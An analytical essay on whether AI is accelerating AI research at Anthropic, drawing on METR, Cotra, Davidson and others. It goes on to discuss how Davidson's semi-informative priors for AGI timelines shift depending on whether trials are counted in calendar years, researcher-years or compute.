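An industry can seem to accelerate when a faster-growing company takes the lead. Benjamin Todd describes this effect in AI revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

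This account could also explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when all developers are included. OpenAI's fast progress after 2024 would raise the industry's earlier slope, making the later slope a smaller multiple of it. METR itself warns that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would inflate the 1.9 ratio.

The weakness of the argument is that Anthropic's trend steepened only about eight months after the company released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning only later, but nobody outside the company has the figures to show it. The two explanations can also both be true, since METR gives AI most of the credit only for the pace in October 2026 and accepts that other factors mattered more at the start.

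The two explanations predict different trends. If reinforcement learning caused the doubling, Anthropic's line should stay straight and then flatten as that method runs out of room to grow. If AI labour caused it, the line should keep bending upwards as the models get better at research, and other labs with equally good agents should show a second break of their own. One year of data from one lab is too little to tell a straight line from one that bends slightly upwards.

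### How much of the credit belongs to research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses this gap. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, each extra chip for testing them becomes more valuable, so a sensible lab will buy or reassign more chips. Part of the speed-up that METR credits to AI would then come from those added chips.

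Tadepalli uses a formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 · K^0.45

where L is research labour, human and AI together, and K is research compute. Suppose AI multiplies labour by some factor, and the lab raises research compute by the same factor above its earlier trend. Progress then speeds up by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, that gives AI labour 44% of the acceleration and research compute 36%. The other 20% is whatever METR put down to causes other than AI.

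Suppose the total speed-up is a factor of two. The 80% then corresponds to a factor of 1.74, which is 1.36 from labour multiplied by 1.28 from compute. If Anthropic's chips had stayed on their old trend, the same AI help would have sped up its progress by a factor of 1.36, leaving aside the other causes.

Tadepalli's split depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew along with labour. If the company raised research compute only by the square root of the gain in labour, AI's share would be 57%, and if it didn't raise compute above trend at all, the share would be 80%. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth of the company's total compute spending at fourfold. If research compute had been growing at that rate, matching the gain in labour would have required sevenfold growth in the year, while Anthropic also needed chips for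 a fast-growing number of customers. The company could have moved chips to research from other uses, but scarce chips make a full match less likely.

The labour data point the same way. If compute stayed on trend, AI must have multiplied research labour by about 2.7 to produce the 1.74-fold speed-up, which is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code. If compute had instead risen in step with labour, the same 2.7-fold gain would have made progress 2.7 times as fast, near the top of METR's range. This is weak evidence, because both the code data and METR's ratio are rough.

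Anthropic could answer the question by publishing how much compute went to research each quarter. A single figure would not be enough, because the dispute is about growth over the year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the company proposes to track publicly.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If AI had not made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips, so in one sense AI caused the whole 80%. Tadepalli's split is instead relevant to how fast progress would go if the supply of research chips stopped growing. He concludes that the split strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

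### Whether the speed-up compounds

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the assessment is the most important news about AI risk in years, though she did not work on it or see the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company reaches when capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed the policy's early warning threshold by mid-July.

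She then considers what the doubled pace implies about the researchers. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, and training compute stayed on trend. So for capability to improve twice as fast, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (With training compute growing fivefold a year, the factor is 3.5 if algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and 2.7 if it used to grow tenfold.) She uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

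Finding better algorithms takes experimental compute as well as labour. If the two count equally and only labour has risen, the labour gain must be the square of the gain in algorithms, which puts it between fourfold and ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a labour gain of roughly tenfold and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. A tenfold gain means that each researcher would do ten days of work in every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times the staff.

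| Measure of AI's effect on research labour | Date | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of own work, survey median | early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | METR |
| Gain implied by eight times the code | second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | Kwa |
| Own output, Anthropic staff survey | March 2026 | 4 | Kwa |
| Own speed, Anthropic staff polls | October 2026 | 12 | Brinsa |
| Gain needed to double the pace | October 2026 | about 10 | Cotra |

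Cotra notes that her figure of ten matches the polls well. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and feeling that one works twelve times faster is very different from producing twelve times as much useful research.

Her last step is steeper under the harder-ideas equation than in her own account. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and algorithmic efficiency, which used to triple each year, starts to improve 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. It then grows nearly 16-fold a year, and research effort must also grow 16-fold a year to sustain that pace. The old trends in people and chips supply a threefold increase a year. If compute and labour count equally, AI must multiply labour by 6 at the start, 14 after three months and 33 after six. A tenfold multiplier is therefore enough only if AI became the main cause recently, as METR's account of late 2025 allows, or if ideas are getting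 harder to find more slowly than this version of the equation assumes. Otherwise, some of the doubling had other causes.

If the speed-up compounds, AI would advance quickly. For example, if the first generation of models took six months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into a single year. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within about a year.

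Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will automate AI research soon, because AI is already better at it than he had realised. He thinks it only moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating after that. Continued acceleration requires a loop in which better models add research labour, the added labour raises total research effort, and the added effort produces better models. He thinks the METR findings greatly strengthen the case for the first step and slightly strengthen the case for the last.

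The middle link connects Davidson's argument to Tadepalli's. Davidson argues that if extra labour alone doubled the pace, a shortage of compute does not cancel every gain in labour. This holds only if growth in research compute did not speed up as well. Otherwise, the episode is much weaker evidence of what extra labour can do without extra chips. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson still thinks compute could become the constraint a little later.

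### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI can speed up a lab's work without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* only if AI progress would keep speeding up with no further growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. They reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines must lead to an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, even fully automated research can slow down.

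The condition comes from the Jones equation with one addition, a path by which better models help research. Let a be the percentage rise in capability from 1% better algorithms, and b the percentage rise in the speed of discovery from 1% more capability. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency A then raises the speed of discovery, dA/dt, by (1 − β)% directly and by a·b% through better models. Growth speeds up if the total is more than 1%:

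(1 − β) + a·b > 1, or simply a·b > β

So the help that models give to research has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a 1% gain in algorithms must increase that help by more than 1%. If β is 0.48, as estimated for computer chess, an increase of just over 0.48% is enough.

Cunningham and colleagues made rough estimates of this in September 2026, before METR reported on Anthropic. They calculate that the condition holds if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, enough to double research productivity every five points. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, which doubles productivity about every eight points.

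A rough calculation shows why the threshold is about 15%. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, or almost four doublings. The frontier gains about 15.5 ECI points a year, so each doubling of effective compute is worth about four points. With a return to research of 1, productivity has to double whenever efficiency does. That means doubling every four points, or growing 19% per point, which is close to the 15% threshold.

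The 9% rate also agrees with what Anthropic staff have reported. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, it compounds to a fourfold gain, which was the staff's median answer in March. A rate of 15% would compound to a ninefold gain.

The later polls don't clearly change the picture. If the gain really had reached twelvefold by October 2026, and the frontier had risen 14 points a year since February 2025, each point would have raised productivity by about 11%. On Anthropic's own index, which has lately risen by about 29 points a year, the figure is nearer 6 or 7%, because the same gain in productivity is spread over more points. The threshold would fall if a given improvement in algorithms now yields more points than it used to. These calculations are too crude to establish whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the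 feedback has been getting stronger.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion. The feedback can weaken again as research runs short of experimental compute, chips to run the agents on, or the kinds of judgment that AI still lacks. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. The loop could speed up without bringing AGI much closer if AI improved rapidly at optimising the benchmarks used in AI research but slowly at everything else. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

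## What the period implies for priors on AGI

The importance of faster AI research for AGI depends on how far away AGI is, which nobody can measure. Priors on AGI don't require that measurement because they combine a guess about how often ambitious projects succeed with a count of the failed attempts so far. The boom since 2012 only adds to that count, and the addition could be 14 or about 2,100, depending on what counts as an attempt.

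### Laplace's rule and its repair

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for events that have never happened. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Each failure shifts probability toward smaller values of p. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

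AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks 20% is too high, because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The rule's result also depends on the length of each trial. The ten-year figure falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

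He keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The *first-trial probability*, 1/N, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. The *regime start* is the date before which failure tells us almost nothing, and he mostly uses 1956. The trial definition is the unit of time or effort. The number of *virtual successes*, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds on to the first guess as failures pile up. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

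1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Suppose N is 100 and 50 trials have failed. If v is 0.1, the estimated chance of success on the next trial drops from 1/100 to 1/600. Davidson finds this far too large a change, since 50 failures are no surprise when each trial has a 1% chance of success. If v is 10, the estimate drops only to 1/105. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which gives 1/150.

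With one virtual success, the chance of AGI over several trials has a simple form. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (N+n−1)/(N+n). If it does, the one after fails with probability (N+n)/(N+n+1), and so on. When we multiply m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the chance that all m trials fail is (N+n−1)/(N+n+m−1). The chance of AGI within m further trials is therefore

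1 − (N+n−1)/(N+n+m−1) = m/(N+n+m−1)

Davidson's central first-trial probability for calendar years is 1/300. With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches his figure of 4% by 2036. It gives 8.9% with N = 100 and 1.5% with N = 1,000.

The 64 years of failure to build AGI lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 4% must therefore have thought it extremely hard from the start. Davidson concludes that the long failure is weak evidence against building AGI soon.

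### Choosing the odds for each unit

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimates it from four groups of comparable cases. The one he trusts most is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to succeed, but they include no failures, so he adjusts the probability downwards and assumes a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of effort. That gives 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that they suggest a ceiling of about 1/130. He sets another ceiling at 1/100 because a higher value would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs if applied to everything scientists are now trying to build. Famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, though he doubts that solving one resembles building AGI. He considers all four arguments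 weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

Davidson's second unit is a 1% rise in total researcher-years worked so far. It follows from the harder-ideas view. In the Jones equation with λ = 1, algorithmic efficiency grows as a fixed power of cumulative research, so each 1% of extra research produces the same percentage improvement. If each such improvement has the same chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% of research. Davidson rejects counting each researcher-year as a trial, which corresponds to the fixed-rate view. With a growing workforce, that unit would concentrate the probability in a narrow range of years, and even after a million years of failure, AGI would seem as likely as ever to arrive in the next year.

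To convert his calendar-year guess into this unit, Davidson takes 4.3% a year as the usual growth rate of research effort, which is the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, a year contains about 4.2 trials (ln(1.043)/ln(1.01)). N therefore has to be about 4.2 times as large, or roughly 1,270, for both units to give the same forecast in a typical field. A field that grows faster than 4.3% a year then gets a higher probability of success than it would under calendar years. The number of AI papers had grown about 11% a year, which means 10.5 trials a year, or 671 by the end of 2020 and 168 more by 2036. The formula gives 8%, again matching Davidson's own figure.

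The third unit is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute yet used to develop an AI system. To use it, he needs to estimate X, the number of doublings of compute equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. He bases X on the 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition that Hernandez and Brown measured over seven years, which is 5.5 doublings. Cumulative researcher-years roughly doubled in that period. With X at 5, N becomes about 6,300. He starts the count at the compute that one dollar bought in 1956, which implies about 4,090 failed trials by 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest run that year costs $100 million and about 12% if it costs $100 billion.

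He also tries a more speculative method based on biology. It estimates that a human brain performs 10^24 operations by the age of 30, and that the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors performed 10^41 in total. One version gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time computation reaches 10^24 operations. Another starts the count at 10^21 operations, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, and gives a 50% chance by 10^41. Averaging these with his other compute estimates raises the central figure to 15%.

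| Unit | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The entries are Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020. The last column mostly counts failures from 2000, when he thinks computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, so it includes fewer of them.

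For his overall forecast he gives each unit an initial weight of 30% and keeps 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the rules under which AGI was more likely to arrive before 2020. This gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100. He chose the weights by intuition.

### Fourteen trials or two thousand

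For compute and researcher-years, the two effort units, the number of trials in a period is ln(final/initial)/ln(1.01), where final/initial is the factor by which the input grew. If the compute used in the largest run grew fourfold a year from 2012 to 2020 and fivefold a year after that, it grew about a billionfold in all, which makes 2,090 trials. Researcher-years are harder to count. Steady growth of 11% a year gives 147 trials. Attendance at large AI conferences grew 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, and if the workforce had grown that fast since 2012, the count would be about 220.

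| Unit | Trials 1956–2012 | Trials 2012–2026 | Share since 2012 | Chance of AGI in 2012–2026, as seen in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 56 | 14 | 20% | 4% |
| Researcher-years, growing 11% throughout | 590 | 147 | 20% | 7% |
| Researcher-years, growing 21% since 2012 | 590 | 220 | 27% | 10% |
| Compute in the largest run | 2,970 | 2,090 | 41% | 18% |

The last column uses the formula with Davidson's central first-trial probabilities to give the chance that the boom's trials would produce AGI. With one virtual success, that chance is almost exactly the percentage by which their failure lowers the odds of success on the next trial. Fourteen years without AGI therefore cut the odds per trial by 4% if we count years as trials and by 18% if we count compute.

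If effort grows steadily, each year contains the same number of effort trials. Under a researcher-year prior with 11% growth throughout, the boom therefore counts the same as any other 14 years, as it does under a calendar-year prior. The boom stands out only if growth in the input sped up, as it did for training compute around 2010. A narrower definition of the field can have the same effect. The number of people publishing on deep learning in computer vision grew about 1.9-fold a year up to 2022, and if that growth had lasted from 2012 to 2026, there would have been about 900 trials.

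A forecaster might start the calendar count in 2012, arguing that AlexNet began a new regime and that earlier failures are irrelevant. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the chance of AGI in the next ten years only from 2.6% to 3.1%. For someone who thinks deep learning made AGI fairly easy and so uses 1/50, it raises the chance from 8% to 14%.

Forecasts that tie AGI to research effort also depend on predicting that effort, which grew faster than forecasters expected. Davidson's central case had the largest training run costing $1 billion in 2036, with computing a hundred times cheaper than in 2020. This implies about 1,000 compute trials in 16 years. If compute grew fivefold a year, about 970 of them took place in the first six years. His conservative case had the largest run costing $100 million in 2036, but GPT-4.5's final run had already cost perhaps $400 million by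 early 2025.

Other forecasts from those years made a similar error. A 2025 review by John Crox, described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared later compute-based models by Ajeya Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found that both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. By then, revised calculations had moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, which the Astral Codex Ten article calls late by today's standards.

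The extra compute has also tested the guess that training AGI would take about as much computation as a human upbringing, or 10^24 operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, so at fivefold annual growth the largest run passed 10^24 within a year and would now be near 5 × 10^27. AGI did not arrive at the point where that guess implied even odds. The guess based on evolution is still about 13 orders of magnitude higher, so the boom provides little evidence about it.

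### Which unit the evidence favours

The absence of AGI so far can't settle whether calendar years, researcher-years or compute is the right unit. If someone had given the three equal weight in 2012, with researcher-years growing 11% a year, then after updating on the 14 years without AGI they would now give 36% to calendar years, 34% to researcher-years and 30% to compute. The weights have changed little because none of the units made AGI likely by now.

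The better test is whether progress kept pace with the number of trials, because every definition of a trial implies that each trial brings the same progress on average. Around 2010 the number of compute trials roughly tripled, from about 47 a year to about 140. AI patents went from doubling every ten years to doubling every two and a half or three, and benchmark records improved about as fast. That is close to the expected rate if trials are measured in compute, and much faster than expected if they are measured in calendar years. The large gain from running transformers at greater scale also favours compute, since some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from bigger runs.

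The compute unit does worse after 2024. Compute trials continued at about 160 a year, or perhaps fewer, yet the ECI rose nearly twice as fast as before. If METR is right, Anthropic's later speed-up came mostly from AI labour, which neither headcount nor the size of the largest run measures. Including AI labour in the unit would have given more trials. Davidson suggested a joint unit of labour and compute as future work, and the boom is a good reason to develop one. The calendar year is hard to call the best unit on this record, but it may be the best for part of the problem, such as experiments that take months however many chips a lab owns.

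Even if we choose compute, the forecast still depends on the exchange rate X, which is nearly the same quantity as the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and researcher-years grow 11%, X is about 10. If research effort triples too, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the frontier labs, X is about 1. If compute keeps growing fivefold until the end of 2029 and then only as fast as chips get cheaper, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10% with X at 1, 6% with X at 5 and 4% with X at 10.

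### When compute or hiring slows

If labs stop expanding, an effort-indexed prior falls because fewer trials fit into each year, while a time-indexed prior doesn't change because the years keep passing.

The next table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036, using the same formula, Davidson's central inputs and 70 years of failure. When growth stops, the number of researchers and spending on the largest run stay level, but cheaper chips still raise that run's compute by a factor of 1.4 a year.

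| Unit | Growth continues | Growth stops after 2029 | Growth stops now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Researcher-years | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Compute in the largest run | 12% | 6% | 3% |

The 12% is out of reach because compute growth must slow within the forecast period. The cost of a frontier training run has been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $275 trillion in ten years, more than the world produces in a year. Most of the extra probability from a compute-indexed prior therefore falls in the next few years. If AGI doesn't arrive before the slowdown, the yearly odds drop to roughly those of a calendar-based prior.

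A prior with an end point is even more sensitive to growth in compute. Davidson's log-uniform version spreads 80% of its probability evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 operations and reserves 20% for anything beyond. Starting from 5 × 10^27 operations, it gives a 38% chance of AGI over ten years of fivefold annual growth, but only 8% if spending stalls now. He recommends this prior to people who are confident that evolution's compute would be enough for AGI.

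*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same reasoning to time horizons, a capability that METR can measure. In its model, time horizons depend on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation with experimental compute as its only input. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, this implies that time horizons rise as a fixed power of effective compute and grow at a rate proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in time horizons halves too.

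The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which roughly follow the old trend until about 2028 and then slow. With this slowdown, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years, because models would reach it later and more of the wait falls in the slow period.

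A test of one part of the model used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same methods at several sizes. On a logarithmic chart, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and a version of the forecast that allows for this has longer delays, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

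This test supports the model's assumption that more training compute improves capability, but not its assumption that more experimental compute produces better algorithms. The assumption about algorithms accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If that pace held regardless of what labs spent, as it would on the calendar view, halving the growth of training compute would slow the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter.

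Adding human researchers to the model changes little. The paper calculates that halving compute growth while hiring continues would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But it acknowledges that the model rules out by construction the case in which AI labour drives progress without more compute. Evidence from Anthropic has since made that case more plausible.

The baseline is also out of date. It assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but METR estimates that it has doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, the horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a month of work, about 167 hours, in early 2027. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody may be able to confirm that models have reached a month. If the faster trend holds, models will pass that milestone before OpenAI's projected slowdown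 begins.

### Objections to counting trials

Many people object to treating each year or each 1% of compute as another trial with the same chance of producing AGI. Researchers build on earlier results, so the odds in 1957 were surely lower than in 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's summary argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the prior "useless".

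Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic and gives three replies. First, a forecaster can start the count later, once success has become possible. Second, a forecaster can require several separate achievements before AGI, each with its own prior. If the chance over the first century stays the same, this lowers the odds in the early decades and raises them afterwards. The central calendar forecast then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Third, he argues that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort AGI might need. He thinks any reasonable distribution built on the same judgments should give an answer within a factor of two. Epoch AI lists the constant chance of success as a weakness of the framework, but notes that requiring several achievements relaxes it.

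The second reply works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that three independent ones remained, none of them achieved in 64 years of work, the chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule would fall from 20% to 0.8%. An argument about which abilities are missing, such as good judgment in current models, can therefore change the forecast much more than the choice of unit. But this calculation assumes the achievements are unrelated. If a single method such as reinforcement learning would supply all three, the chance returns to about 20%.

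The other main objection is that the prior uses only one fact about AI, that AGI hasn't arrived. Under this prior, the chance of AGI in the coming year fell from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 370 at the end of 2026, while models went from writing short passages of text to doing half a day's programming.

Davidson designed his prior to reflect what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and had received only annual reports on research inputs and the news that AGI had not arrived. Anyone with better evidence should then adjust it. He and Epoch AI pointed out that the near-term figures were too high for people who could see how far the systems of the time were from AGI. A forecaster who was sure in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025 could count those years as failures in advance, which cut Davidson's 8% estimate to 4.6%.

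Visible progress was a reason to lower the forecast in 2021 but is now a reason to raise it. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely the recent record is if AGI is close than if it is distant. To raise the calendar prior's 2.6% chance over ten years to 50%, the evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives within the decade as if it doesn't. Starting from 6%, it would have to be about 16 times as likely. The choice of unit therefore changes the strength of evidence required by a little more than a factor of two. People disagree by more than that about how strongly a rising time horizon suggests that AGI is close, especially since models still do worse on tasks that depend on judgment.

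### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely now mostly start from measured progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is an example from just before the latest speed-up. It extended METR's trend in task length and estimated that models would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Because progress over the previous year had been slower than its author expected, it roughly halved its estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years. It also predicted that compute growth would start to slow near the end of the four years.

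The AI Futures Model is more explicit about effort. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model's first version forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model uses METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute this requires. The forecast is therefore indexed to effort, like Davidson's compute prior, but it estimates the distance to a definite target instead of treating that distance as unknown. After new evidence on revenue and on how much AI helps researchers, the update moved the dates slightly closer and the forecasters became somewhat more confident.

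Cotra's naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic predicts superintelligence within about a year, which is the most aggressive of the three 2026 forecasts. Davidson drew more cautious conclusions from the same findings.

These forecasts concern different events, so their dates can't be compared directly. An AI that replaces programmers at one company may still fall well short of doing virtually any cognitive task as cheaply as a person. A slowdown in compute would also affect the forecasts differently. The AI Futures target would take longer to reach, because it is an amount of effective compute. Cotra's extrapolation would be less affected if AI labour could replace the missing chips, and would fail if it couldn't. A calendar prior would give the same 3% in every case.
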